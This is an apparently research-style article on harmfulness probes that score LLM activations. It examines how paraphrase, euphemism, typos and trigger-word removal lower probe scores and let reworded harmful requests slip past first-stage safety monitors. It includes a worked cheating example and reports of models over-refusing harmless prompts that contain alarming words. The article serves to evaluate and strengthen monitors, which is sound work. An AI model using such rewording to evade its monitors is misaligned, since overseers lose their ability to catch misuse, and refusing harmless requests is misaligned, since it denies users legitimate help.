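# Paraphrase, past tense and euphemism as tests of harmfulness probes

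## Harmfulness probes, text classifiers and the reason to reword prompts

A harmfulness probe is a small classifier that scores how harmful a user's request is. Its input is some of the activations, the numbers a large language model computes internally while processing the request. Developers want such detectors because the refusals they train into chat models are unreliable. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) point out in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* that persuasive framing makes a model less likely to refuse, and alarming but harmless wording makes it more likely to. A second language model could check every request, but Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that this could double the cost of a service if the checker is as capable as the model it guards. A probe adds almost no cost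 because it uses activations the guarded model already computes.

Deployed systems already use probes. The findings of Kramár and colleagues informed the misuse probes in user-facing versions of Google's Gemini. For Anthropic's Claude, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, built a safeguard in which a linear probe screens every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. They ran it on production traffic in what they call a shadow deployment. If rewording a harmful request lowers its score enough on a first-stage probe like this one, the request never reaches the stronger classifier.

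Most of the harmful prompts that researchers use to train and test probes state their aim openly, in words that harmless prompts seldom contain. A good result on such prompts therefore doesn't show whether the probe responds to the aim of a request or to its wording. One way to find out is to reword the prompts. Here, "rewording" means any change of wording meant to leave the request itself unchanged, whether by paraphrase, past tense, hypothetical framing, euphemism or code.

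### From a prompt to a score

Text enters a language model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has a vector of several thousand numbers, and the next layer adds its output to that vector. The probe's input comes from these vectors.

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, sets out a typical construction. For one prompt and one layer, Tsatsos averages the vectors of the last 8 tokens. The result is a single vector $x$, with 3,584 numbers in the narrowest of the four base models in the study. Tsatsos then rescales each coordinate, so that none dominates merely because its values are large, and fits a logistic regression to prompts that carry the label "safe" or "unsafe". The probe's score is

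$$s = w \cdot x + b.$$

The dot product multiplies each coordinate of $x$ by its weight in $w$ and adds up the results, and $b$ is a fixed offset. Logistic regression converts the score into a probability, $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ to bring the probabilities close to the labels, without changing the language model. For the narrowest model, $w$ and $b$ together contain 3,585 numbers. The detector flags a prompt when its probability exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, it flags prompts with $s$ above zero.

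Suppose a rewording moves the activation vector from $x$ to $x'$. The score then changes by $w \cdot (x' - x)$, so movement at right angles to $w$ has no effect on it. A reworded prompt can therefore produce quite different activations and still get the same score. Whether it does depends on the direction of $w$, and training can produce any direction that separates the labelled examples. If every unsafe example contained the word "steal" and no safe example did, a direction that tracks the word would separate them as well as one that tracks the aim of the request.

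The builder of a probe also has to choose the token at which to read $x$. In these models a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the request's last token is the first whose activations can reflect the whole request. The chat format then adds a few fixed tokens that close the user's turn and open the reply. The natural places to read $x$ are therefore the last token of the request and the last token before the reply. The choice between them matters, since Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) report in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that activations group by harmfulness at the last token of the request and by whether the model will refuse at the last token before the reply.

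There is no standard layer to probe either. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, mainly use the last layer, and Kramár and colleagues use one from the middle. Tsatsos chose the layer by cross-validation, testing each one on training prompts held back from the fit. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the chosen layer ranged from 12 to 23 depending on which prompts were in the training set.

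### Pooling, hidden layers and Latent Guard

A long prompt has many tokens, and a harmful aim may show in only a few of them. Instead of relying on one read position, a probe can score every token and pool the scores. The mean-pooled linear probe averages $w \cdot x_j$ over all tokens $j$; the max probe keeps only the highest value. An attention probe learns two vectors, $q$ to decide how much each token counts and $v$ to score it:

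$$s = \sum_j \alpha_j\,(v \cdot x_j), \qquad \alpha_j = \frac{e^{q \cdot x_j}}{\sum_k e^{q \cdot x_k}}.$$

The weights $\alpha_j$ sum to one, so this is still an average, but one informative token can outweigh a hundred uninformative ones.

Pooling matters for rewording because it determines how much a single word can affect a probe's score. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) observe in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* that taking the maximum biases a probe towards the most alarming token in the text. Their probes are meant to detect conversations with serious consequences, such as medical advice, which is a broader target than harmful requests. Attention and mean pooling were among the best methods they tested, and probes on the last token alone consistently did badly. Cunningham and colleagues found the single-word problem during training, when one token with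 an extremely high activation could flag a whole exchange, and they fixed it by averaging scores over a sliding window of tokens.

All of the linear versions draw a flat boundary through activation space. An MLP probe (multilayer perceptron, a simple neural network) puts at least one layer of learned units between the activations and the score, which lets the boundary bend. It can pick up combinations of features that a weighted sum misses, but also more accidental patterns in the training set.

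Latent Guard, which Zhao and colleagues propose, learns no weights. It needs only the average activation vector of some harmful requests and the average of some harmless ones, and it scores a new prompt by its closeness to the harmful average minus its closeness to the harmless average. In the form that Mishra and colleagues re-implemented, the score is

$$s = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{\ell=0}^{L}\left[\cos(h_\ell,\mu_\ell^{+})-\cos(h_\ell,\mu_\ell^{-})\right],$$

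where $h_\ell$ is the prompt's activation vector after layer $\ell$ at the chosen read position, $\mu_\ell^{+}$ and $\mu_\ell^{-}$ are the harmful and harmless averages at that layer, and $L$ is the number of layers, with layer 0 the raw token embedding. The cosine is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. The detector flags a prompt when the result is zero or more. The original recipe takes 100 harmful requests that the model refused and 100 harmless ones that it answered.

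With so few examples, this detector differs little from a linear probe. When Mishra and colleagues trained a linear probe on a set of that size, its weight vector pointed almost exactly from the harmless average to the harmful one, with a median cosine of 0.999. The two detectors still differed in which layers they used and how they turned a vector into a score.

### Detectors that work from the text alone

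To find out whether activations add anything, researchers compare probes with detectors that don't use them. The simplest is naive Bayes on word counts, which Wang and colleagues compared with their probes. For each word, it divides the word's frequency in malicious training prompts by its frequency in benign ones and takes the logarithm. It then adds up these logarithms over the words of a new prompt. A word a hundred times as common in malicious prompts contributes about 4.6, the natural logarithm of 100. The method is "naive" because it treats each word as independent of the others. Wang and colleagues also ran it on pairs and triples of adjacent words, which catch set phrases.

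A TF-IDF classifier starts from word counts as well, but scales them so that rare words count more and words found in most prompts count less. A logistic regression then learns one weight per word. Tsatsos remarks that this is the same kind of classifier as the linear probe, with word counts in place of activations. That makes it a fair rival. If the probe does better, the credit goes to its input, because the rest of the machinery is the same. (In Tsatsos's tests the best text-only input was short sequences of characters inside words, which beat whole words.)

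Sentence embeddings are a harder test for a probe. An embedding model is a separate, usually small, language model that turns a text into one vector, with texts of similar meaning close together. Mishra and colleagues train a logistic regression and a small neural network on embeddings of the same prompts their probes get. Such a classifier can still work when a synonym replaces a word, so a text-only classifier can be sensitive to meaning.

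A guard model is a full language model that developers have fine-tuned or instructed to label requests safe or unsafe. Meta's Llama Guard 3 is the one that recurs in this literature. Mishra and colleagues get a continuous score from it by comparing the probabilities it assigns to "unsafe" and "safe" at the point where it would output its label.

### Recall, false alarms and AUROC

A detector with a fixed threshold has a recall, the share of harmful prompts it flags, and a false-alarm rate, the share of harmless prompts it flags. Lowering the threshold can raise both. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) describes the case in which the scores of harmful and harmless requests overlap, so a threshold low enough to catch more harmful requests can also block more legitimate ones.

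AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a random harmful prompt scores above a random harmless one, so 1 is perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. If three harmful prompts score 3, 1 and −2 and two harmless prompts score 0 and −3, the harmful prompt scores higher in five of the six pairs, and the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. With a score threshold of 0.5, the same prompts give a recall of 2/3 and no false alarms.

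A probe with a high AUROC can still have mediocre recall at a low false-alarm rate. The attention probe of McKenzie and colleagues had an average AUROC above 0.95 on their development sets, but at a false-alarm rate of 1%, their best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases, against 55% for the best language-model monitor. Even a 1% rate would wrongly flag ten thousand requests a day on a service that receives a million harmless ones. Mishra and colleagues compare detectors at the same false-alarm rate because any detector can catch more cases by flagging more requests.

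Rewording can change one of these measures without changing another. If a rewording lowers all five scores in the example by 2, the ranking and the AUROC stay the same, but recall at the old threshold drops to one in three. If only the harmful prompts are reworded, their scores become 1, −1 and −4 while the harmless prompts stay at 0 and −3, and the AUROC falls to 0.5. The same drop in the harmful prompts' scores can therefore leave the AUROC unchanged or lower it sharply, depending on whether the harmless prompts were reworded in the same way, which is worth checking in any experiment of this kind.

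### A request to cheat in an exam

A made-up word-weight classifier shows how a detector can miss a reworded request even when the request's aim hasn't changed. Each word contributes a single number that already accounts for its rarity: "cheat" 2.4, "caught" 1.3, "exam" 0.4, "without" 0.3, "answers" 0.2, "notice" 0.1, "test" −0.1, "teacher" −0.2, "chemistry" −0.6, and every other word zero. The classifier adds these numbers to an offset of −1.0 and flags any request whose total is above zero.

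The plain request is "How do I cheat in my chemistry exam without getting caught?" Its score is

$$2.4 - 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.3 + 1.3 - 1.0 = 2.8,$$

which corresponds to a probability of 0.94. Now the indirect version: "How could someone have the answers with them in a chemistry test and the teacher never notice?" Its score is

$$0.2 - 0.6 - 0.1 - 0.2 + 0.1 - 1.0 = -1.6,$$

a probability of 0.17, and the request passes. Nearly all of the plain version's score came from "cheat" and "caught", and both are gone. They are trigger words: common in harmful requests, rare elsewhere, and so usable in place of meaning.

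The same classifier also misclassifies harmless requests as harmful. A teacher's question, "How do I spot pupils who cheat in a chemistry exam without getting caught?", contains all five weighted words from the plain request and scores 2.8.

### What a fall in the score would mean

The same test can be run with a probe in place of the word-weight classifier. The indirect exam question should score about as high as the plain one if the probe responds to meaning, and lower if it responds to particular words, as the word-weight classifier did.

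One reason to hope for the first result is that a language model has to work out what a request asks for in order to answer it, so that information should be somewhere in the activations. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* also argues that an attacker will find Claude's internal representations much harder to manipulate than its output. But when Wang and colleagues compared probes with naive Bayes, the probes scored almost perfectly on familiar data, where naive Bayes came close, and then scored far lower on new datasets. They infer that a probe that detects harmfulness itself should clearly beat a classifier based on word counts.

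That inference is weak if the probe has been tested only on familiar data. When the words in a prompt already reveal its label, a detector of meaning and a detector of words will both score nearly perfectly, so their scores can't distinguish them. Reworded prompts can, provided the probe and the text-only classifiers are trained on the same examples and tested on the same rewordings. If the probe's score drops as far as the TF-IDF classifier's, there is no evidence that the probe detects anything but words. If the probe and a sentence-embedding classifier both keep their scores, the probe detects some kind of meaning, but nothing that required access to the model's internals. The interesting case is a probe that keeps its score when every text-only classifier's score drops.

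Scores on reworded prompts can still be ambiguous. A probe might keep a high score because it detects the model's plan to refuse, a possibility that Mishra and colleagues test at length. A probe's score might also fall for reasons other than reliance on trigger words. Perhaps the model did not understand the euphemism, so its activations did not represent a harmful aim.

Alternatively, the rewording may have changed the request itself. A pupil hiding notes up a sleeve could ask the indirect exam question, but so could a teacher deciding where to stand during the test, so a detector that lowers its score for that sentence has not obviously made a mistake.

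## When a reworded request is still the same request

A detector that scores the indirect exam question below the plain one has made a mistake only if the two are the same request. Two requests can be the same in at least three senses. The sentences may have the same meaning, the people asking may have the same aim, or one answer may satisfy both. In ordinary conversation, requests that meet one of these standards usually meet the others, but many of the rewordings that researchers use to test detectors meet only some of them.

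### Same meaning, same aim, same answer

By the strictest standard, logical equivalence, two statements mean the same if neither could be true while the other was false. Requests aren't true or false, but one can compare what they literally ask for. "Tell me how to open my neighbour's bicycle lock" and "Can you tell me how to open my neighbour's bicycle lock?" literally ask for different things, because "yes" fully answers the question but doesn't carry out the command. But anyone who typed either sentence would have the same aim, and would want instructions for opening the lock rather than a "yes".

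Linguists who study paraphrase mostly accept approximate equivalence. In *What Is a Paraphrase?*, Bhagat and Hovy (2013) list 25 operations that produce "quasi-paraphrases", sentences with approximately the same meaning. They accept "seat 40 students" and "might accommodate 40 students" as a pair, though a bus with 30 seats and standing room could fit only the second description. They also accept "seat" and "cram in", which differ in the speaker's attitude. Two annotators judged ten sentence pairs for each operation. On average, they accepted 95% of synonym swaps, 80% of changes of modality (such as "must buy" to "bought") and 70% of changes of tense. The samples were small and the sentences were statements, so the figures don't establish whether changing the tense changes a request. Bhagat and Hovy expect the usefulness of a paraphrase to depend on the application.

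The theory of speech acts, which separates the content of an utterance from its force, is the better guide to the aim of a request. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* gives the example of "Is the door shut?", "Shut the door!" and "The door is shut", which share a content although only the second is a command. Force can also be indirect. Asking whether someone can pass the salt is normally a request to pass it. The speaker has to intend the request and the hearer has to be able to discern that intention, so a dinner guest who remarks on the fine weather while hoping for the salt has not asked for it.

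That condition matters for euphemisms. If a phrase is so obscure that no reader could work out its aim, the prompt is no longer an indirect version of the harmful request. It is some other request, typed by a person with a private motive. (Coded phrases with a deniable second meaning sit awkwardly in between.)

Requests with different aims can have the same answer. The same instructions would satisfy someone who asks "How do I open my neighbour's bicycle lock without the key?" and someone who asks "How do I open my own bicycle lock without the key?" A pupil who asks how to cheat in a chemistry exam and one who asks where the school keeps the paper the night before may have the same aim but need different answers. A pupil and a teacher can also ask the indirect exam question in the same words with different aims, and a detector that receives only the sentence has to give both the same score.

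In a harmfulness test, a reworded request is still the same request if a reader can recover the same aim from the new text and an answer that satisfied either version would satisfy the other. Requiring the same literal meaning would be too strict, since it would exclude almost all the indirect and euphemistic prompts the test is meant to cover. Requiring only the same answer would be too loose. Asking how to open your own lock and asking how to open a neighbour's would then count as the same request, and a detector that flagged only the second would be marked inconsistent for drawing a sensible distinction. Requiring only the same aim would also be too loose, because harm depends partly on what the asker receives.

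### Checking that the request survived

Researchers seldom read every reworded prompt themselves, and the easiest way to check them is with another language model. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) did this for prompts with typos. They call an edit intent-preserving if a human reader would see the same intent in both versions, and behaviour-preserving if the model's response doesn't change. They argue that edits used to test probes for malicious intent need only be intent-preserving. They took 100 prompts, half of them malicious, and added either a few typos or a typo in every second word. Three models answered the clean and mistyped versions, and a judge model compared the answers.

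The judge found that the model had understood the same request in 94.6% of 594 pairs. With a few typos, the figure was between 96% and 100% for every model and type of prompt, but with a typo in every second word it fell as low as 84%. The responses were equivalent in only 76.6% of pairs. Some of that gap comes from refusals, as the model refused only one version in 27 of the 294 malicious pairs. In most cases, the typos had changed what the model did without changing what the user wanted. So "the same answer" has to mean the answer that would satisfy the user, not the one a particular model gives.

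The judge in this check read responses, so the 94.6% figure measures whether the tested models understood the mistyped prompts. This is useful when the probe reads the same model, since a probe can hardly detect an aim that the model missed. It is less direct evidence of what a human reader would understand. The judge also refused to assess six pairs, all built from one biosecurity prompt. Such refusals are likely to remove the most serious items from a harmfulness test.

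In a study of probes for concepts such as the sentiment of a review, Klein (2026), *Decodability Is Not Validity*, tested how far two judge models could be trusted to check edited texts. Each edit was meant to change one attribute, such as a restaurant reviewer's opinion of the food, while leaving the opinion of the service the same. The judges saw the original and edited texts without knowing which was which or what was supposed to change. Depending on the dataset, both judges accepted between 41% and 93% of the edits.

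For the restaurant reviews, Klein could compare these verdicts with human labels. Of the pairs that both judges accepted, 94% were correct, compared with 83% of all the pairs they judged, but they also rejected half of the correct edits. Klein calls acceptance by both judges "a filter, not verified correctness". Klein also planted errors in edits that had already passed. At most 10% of reversed opinions got past both judges, but one judge on its own accepted 58% to 68% of edits that made an opinion clearly stronger or weaker. This is a serious weakness here, because many tests of harmfulness detectors soften the wording of a request, and a judge has to detect when the softening has also changed the request itself.

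Human annotators need careful instructions too. For a set of 500 reworded questions, *Hallucination-R1* (2026) describes a rule close to the combined standard above. At least three graduate students compared each pair and decided by majority. They were to accept a pair only if the new version kept the key entities, relations and conditions and the "answer-bearing intent". In *Brittlebench* (2026), experts rated paraphrases on a five-point scale, and the researchers included some deliberately bad ones so that the annotators would use the bottom of the scale. GPT-4o, which had also written the paraphrases, served as the judge and found only five failures in 2,400. It agreed with the humans 94% of the time, but about 98% of ratings were fours and fives, so much of that agreement would have occurred by chance. Weighted kappa, which corrects for chance, was 0.68.

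A more demanding check is to examine the answer the asker gets. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, wrote 647 harmful requests at several levels of explicitness and found 344 that a model refused in blunt wording but answered in softer wording. The softer version could simply have been a milder request that the model was right to answer, so Karne graded each answer against the original request. For 297 of the 344, two graders both rated at least one answer harmful.

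This is good evidence that the same answer serves both versions, but it can't show that both have the same aim. Instructions for opening one's own bicycle lock would also be graded harmful if the grader assumed the lock was a neighbour's. Karne checked intent separately, using LLM judges and human annotators. Checking both the answer and the intent gives much stronger evidence than checking either alone.

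Activations can't replace these checks, because a large shift in a model's internal state doesn't necessarily mean that the request has changed. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) reports that meaning-preserving rewrites sometimes shifted the model's internal geometry more than edits that changed the meaning.

If no one checks the labels, a reworded prompt keeps the label of the original. Suppose a test has 100 reworded prompts, all labelled harmful, but 20 have become harmless. A detector that classifies every prompt correctly will flag 80, for a measured recall of 80%, while one that flags anything on the topic will get 100%. The test would rank the worse detector higher, and the test's builders might conclude that the better one is fragile.

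The way prompts are selected can make labelling errors more common. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) describes a pool of 13,527 harmful prompts that carry the source dataset's label, "not a per-prompt judgment". The researchers built the pool by repeatedly keeping the prompts that a TF-IDF classifier was least able to distinguish from harmless ones. This is a sensible way to remove trigger words, but it probably also concentrates any labelling errors in the source, because a harmless prompt mislabelled as harmful is hard to distinguish from other harmless prompts.

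### The door-in-the-face twins

The clearest case of a rewrite that changes the request comes from a study of persuasion. The door-in-the-face technique is to ask for something large, wait for the refusal, and then ask for something smaller. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tried it on nine models in August 2026. It did not significantly increase compliance with requests from public benchmarks that the models sometimes refused. Jordan suspected this was because most of those requests asked for something usable, such as a procedure, a script or a template, rather than an opinion or an explanation, which exists only as prose.

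Jordan tested this with 265 cases in which a model had refused a request for usable content in some attempts but not in others. Each request got a twin, written by a model, that asked for an explanation of the same topic. The model that had refused the original then received the twin four times. In 263 of the 265 cases it always complied. If the rewriting had made no difference, the refusal record of the originals would predict about 29. (A stricter count, which holds every disagreement between the two judges against the twin, gives 257.)

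In an invented example, "Write a doctor's note that gets me out of the chemistry exam" asks for a forgery. "Explain why schools want a doctor's note when a pupil misses an exam" has the same topic and many of the same words, but a perfect answer to it would not give the pupil a note, so by the same-answer standard it is a different request. A detector that flags the first and passes the second is correct, but a test that counted the pair as a rewording would count this as an error.

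Jordan measured refusals rather than detector scores, though one of the two exceptions occurred because a provider's input classifier blocked the twin. The study is a limited guide to harmful requests because its twins came from benign and controversial prompts, with none from the set that Jordan classed as harmful. It also had no control that changed the wording but still asked for the usable content, so some of the effect could come from the new phrasing. An explanation can itself be harmful if it contains enough detail, so each twin needs its own label, whatever one expects that label to be.

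### Two opposite errors

*Balanced Adversarial Training* (2022) names the two ways a classifier can go wrong on pairs like these. A fickle classifier changes its verdict when the meaning stays the same, and an obstinate one keeps its verdict when the meaning changes. The word-weight classifier in the exam example was fickle about the pupil's two questions and obstinate about the teacher's.

A test made only of rewordings can't show whether a detector responds to changes in meaning. A detector that flags every prompt will look perfectly robust because its output never changes. Adding pairs in which a small edit turns a harmful request into a harmless one addresses this. XSTest, for example, contrasts unsafe prompts with safe ones in similar words. Language models can also fail to respond to changes in meaning. *Small Edits, Big Consequences* (2025) reports that when a single swap reversed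 a programming task or changed its units, fewer than half of six frontier models adjusted their answers.

Klein's results suggest that one kind of pair can't stand in for the other. The most accurate probes for opinions of a restaurant's service all responded strongly when an edit changed the opinion of the service. When an edit changed only the opinion of the food, their responses ranged from almost none to nearly a full change of class. Klein also included placebo edits, which swapped neutral words for synonyms, to measure how much the scores move when nothing of interest has changed. *Balanced Adversarial Training* warns that a synonym can alter the meaning in context, so even placebo edits need checking.

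### Scoring the pairs

Let $s_i$ be a detector's score for the original version of prompt $i$, $s'_i$ its score for the reworded version, and $t$ the threshold. Three measures are useful:

- the share of verdict flips, meaning pairs with one score above $t$ and one below, counted separately in each direction;
- the average drop, $s_i - s'_i$, divided by the gap between the average scores of harmful and harmless prompts, so that detectors with different scales are comparable (Klein's measure has this form);
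- recall on the original and on the reworded harmful prompts, at the same threshold.

If rewording a harmful request actually makes it harmless, the probe's verdict should change too.

The threshold should stay fixed because a deployed detector has no information about which prompts someone has reworded. Karne, for instance, set each threshold once, at a 1% false-alarm rate on 10,000 harmless prompts, and kept it for every level of explicitness.

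A worked example shows how much the choice of measure matters. Suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One per cent of them lie above 2.33, so $t = 2.33$ gives a false-alarm rate of 1%. Harmful prompts in their original wording have the same spread around a mean of 4. Write $\Phi(z)$ for the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$. Recall is then

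$$\Phi(4 - 2.33) = \Phi(1.67) = 0.95.$$

AUROC is the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. The difference between their scores has mean 4 and standard deviation $\sqrt{2}$, so the AUROC is $\Phi(4/\sqrt{2}) = 0.998$.

If a rewording lowers every harmful score by 2 and leaves the harmless scores unchanged, AUROC becomes $\Phi(2/\sqrt{2}) = 0.92$, which still looks respectable. But recall falls to $\Phi(2 - 2.33) = \Phi(-0.33) = 0.37$, so the detector misses 63% of harmful prompts instead of 5%.

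The two measures differ because most harmless prompts score near 0, still below most of the reworded prompts, while the threshold is within the highest 1% of harmless scores. Lowering the threshold wouldn't fix the detector, because catching 95% of the reworded prompts would require a threshold of 0.33, and 37% of harmless prompts score above that.

Counting flips can reveal changes that both measures miss. For example, another rewording could leave the mean at 4 but reshuffle the scores, so that a prompt's new score is unrelated to its old one.

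| | Original wording | Every score 2 lower | Scores reshuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.998 | 0.92 | 0.998 |
| Recall at 2.33 | 95% | 37% | 95% |
| Average drop, as a share of the original gap | – | 0.5 | 0 |
| Verdicts that flip | – | 58% | 9% |

Rewording could change a detector's classification of 9% of the prompts, half in each direction, and leave its recall and AUROC unchanged. *perturber* (2026) reports a real example from multiple-choice questions, not harmfulness detection. One type of edit changed around fifty answers on each model but left every model's accuracy almost unchanged.

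In real detectors too, recall can fall much more than AUROC. When David and colleagues added a few typos to both malicious and harmless prompts, the AUROC of a probe on a single token fell from 0.998 to 0.9925. Its recall fell from 97.4% to 85.4%, even though they reset the threshold to keep the false-alarm rate at 1%.

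## What probes learn from trigger words and phrasing

Much of the evidence that harmfulness probes respond to wording instead of meaning comes from experiments by Wang and colleagues, published in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2026. They conclude that probes learn two kinds of surface cue: trigger words, and "instructional patterns", the phrasing and format that a dataset's harmful prompts share. Their results show that a probe will learn such cues when its training data contain them. Whether a probe could learn something better from better data is a separate question, and studies of it have had mixed results.

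### Familiar prompts and new ones

Wang and colleagues trained probes on seven chat models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Each probe was a support vector machine, a classifier that finds the boundary with the widest gap between two classes, and its input was the activation vector of the prompt's last token. For each training set, they took up to 500 prompts each from one harmful and one harmless dataset and held back a fifth for testing. Accuracy on the held-back prompts was over 98%.

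They then tested probes on datasets not used in training. The probes in this test were trained on Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions, and one of two harmful sets, BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. The new harmful prompts came from HarmBench and AdvBench, two standard collections of harmful requests. Accuracy on these collections equals recall, because every prompt in them is harmful, and it ranged from 0% to 43%. On Dolly, a new set of harmless prompts, accuracy was 79% to 95%.

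Nine of the 14 probes flagged a smaller share of HarmBench prompts than of harmless Dolly prompts, so their low recall at a fixed threshold is unlikely to mean only that the threshold was too high for the new prompts. In the most extreme case, a probe on Gemma 3 27B flagged 10% of the Dolly prompts and none of the HarmBench prompts, which is fewer HarmBench prompts than it would have caught by flagging 10% at random.

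A probe that does worse than chance has still learned some feature of the prompts, which may be their grammatical form. Most prompts in Alpaca and AdvBench are commands, such as Alpaca's "Give three tips for staying healthy", while ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions. A probe could separate Alpaca from ForbiddenQuestions by telling commands from questions, and it would then classify AdvBench as harmless. This is probably only part of the explanation, since Dolly contains many questions and the probes classified most of them as harmless.

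On familiar data, naive Bayes had accuracies of 0.84 to 1.00, and above 0.95 for most combinations of datasets. Training probes and text classifiers on one source and testing them on another is more informative, because similar scores on familiar data can't settle what a probe detects. *Latent Safety Probes* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test, in which the probes had an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.89 on the new source and a TF-IDF classifier had 0.61.

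How closely word counts match a probe's performance also depends on the task. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.98 for TF-IDF alone on toxicity and jailbreak data. On sentiment classification, where "not bad" means good, TF-IDF reached only 0.83, while a method that used activations reached 0.97.

### Harmless content in a harmful frame

In a more direct experiment, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful words in four datasets with harmless words of similar sound or shape, keeping the grammar and length. For example, "How do I steal a bicycle?" might become "How do I steer a bicycle?" They gave these "cleaned" prompts to probes trained on the original harmful dataset and on Alpaca or Dolly.

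A cleaned prompt is harmless, so the correct verdict is "benign". The probes gave that verdict for only 8% to 37% of the cleaned prompts, which means that they flagged 63% to 92%. (One sentence in the 2025 text predicts that a probe sensitive to meaning would do badly on the cleaned prompts. That would follow only if the prompts kept the label "malicious", and the paraphrase experiment makes sense only if they didn't.)

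GPT-4o then paraphrased the cleaned prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench to remove the original phrasing as well. Accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. The table shows each result as the share of prompts that the probes flagged.

| Test prompts | Correct verdict | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench and AdvBench, absent from training | harmful | 0–43% |
| Dolly, absent from training | harmless | 5–21% |
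| Cleaned prompts | harmless | 63–92% |
| Cleaned prompts, paraphrased | harmless | 0–17% |
| XSTest's safe prompts | harmless | 40–80% |

Except on XSTest, a detector would get much the same results if it flagged prompts solely for being phrased like its harmful training prompts. This is good evidence that these probes relied on phrasing. Changing the type of classifier made little difference, as logistic regression and a small neural network also classified only 23% to 30% of the cleaned prompts correctly.

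The training data are enough to explain this, though. Every training prompt with AdvBench's phrasing was harmful, so nothing in training favoured a rule about harm over a rule about phrasing. The results on the cleaned prompts show that the probes learned the rule about phrasing, but the activations may still have contained enough information for a probe to learn the rule about harm.

The recovery after paraphrasing is weaker evidence than it looks. A probe that labels anything unfamiliar as harmless would also reach close to 100% accuracy on harmless paraphrases, and the results on HarmBench and AdvBench suggest that these probes label most unfamiliar prompts that way. The paraphrased prompts were also originally harmless, so the experiment doesn't measure how rewording a harmful request changes a probe's score.

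### Alarming words

XSTest includes safe prompts that use alarming words harmlessly, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" Wang and colleagues' probes flagged 40% to 80% of these safe prompts, well above their false-alarm rate on Dolly, so the alarming words probably raise the scores. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) describes a similar problem in professional use, where probes that score text as it streams in often misclassify harmless prompts that contain sensitive biological terms.

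*The Illusion of Intent* reports that deleting the most predictive words from the prompts lowered the probes' AUROC from 1.0 to below 0.10. A score this far below chance is odd, because it means the probes almost always scored harmful prompts lower than harmless ones. The deletion must have left or created some other cue that reversed the ranking.

Some of this sensitivity may come from the language model itself. *Which Words a Model Fears* tested eight models on prompts that all of them had previously answered. Adding one irrelevant harm-related word to the end of a prompt raised the refusal rate by 10 to 49 percentage points. The paper also compared how 24 such words changed the activations just before the reply. For 21 of them, the average change pointed in nearly the same direction. These results concern refusal, not probes, but a probe that reads those activations could respond to an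 irrelevant word simply because the model does.

### Asking the model

Wang and colleagues also asked three of the models directly to classify each prompt as safe or unsafe. The models correctly classified 96.5% to 100% of the prompts in Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models understand harmfulness and that the probes fail to use this understanding.

The result shows that the models can recognise the HarmBench and AdvBench prompts that the probes missed, and they did so without a training set of labelled prompts whose quirks they could pick up. But the four datasets are easy to tell apart. A model that relied on alarming words would also do well on them, and the test left out the cleaned prompts, which would have exposed this. The two methods also differ, because asking a model for a verdict may lead it to compute one that it would not compute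 when reading the request alone.

David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, tested a way to close that gap. After the user's message, they added a short instruction to classify the input, then read the probe at the end of the instruction. On datasets the probes weren't trained on, this raised the average AUROC by 3.8 points on a Llama model, 3.2 on a Gemma model and 0.6 on a Qwen model whose probe already scored near the maximum. An instruction with the meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked about as well as one with "malicious" and "benign". On Llama, an unrelated sentence of similar length didn't help.

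So the benefit came from asking for a classification rather than from putting attack-related words in the instruction. David and Fomin don't claim that the resulting probe detects harmfulness itself. The gain is also small compared with the losses Wang and colleagues measured, though AUROC and accuracy aren't directly comparable.

### Datasets that give away the label

Sometimes the cue is very simple. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports that every AdvBench prompt in its data ended in a full stop, while Alpaca prompts usually did not. A classifier that used only the final punctuation mark had an AUROC above 0.99. Li and colleagues found that item numbers in some of their older test prompts correlated with the labels, and fixed the numbering for a later experiment.

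A probe can use cues like these before the model has done much processing. When Wang and colleagues trained probes on the activations after the first layer, the probes were already 94% to 98% accurate on familiar data, but only 23% to 33% accurate on AdvBench.

A probe can separate harmful prompts from ordinary ones even in a nearly untrained network. Olmo 3 7B is an open model with public checkpoints from throughout its training. At the earliest checkpoint, when the weights are still close to random, the direction from the average Alpaca prompt to the average prompt in BeaverTails (a large set of harmful questions) already separates new prompts from the same sources with an AUROC of about 0.9. A near-random network can't represent harmfulness, but different words still produce different activations in it, and those differences are enough for the probe to separate the prompts.

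When the test prompts ask for the same things in different vocabulary, the probe's AUROC on early checkpoints drops to between 0.6 and 0.8. It then rises unevenly to a high level by the end of training. The fully trained model therefore seems to support a probe that works without the familiar words. The original test prompts did not reveal this because the probe scored well on them from the start.

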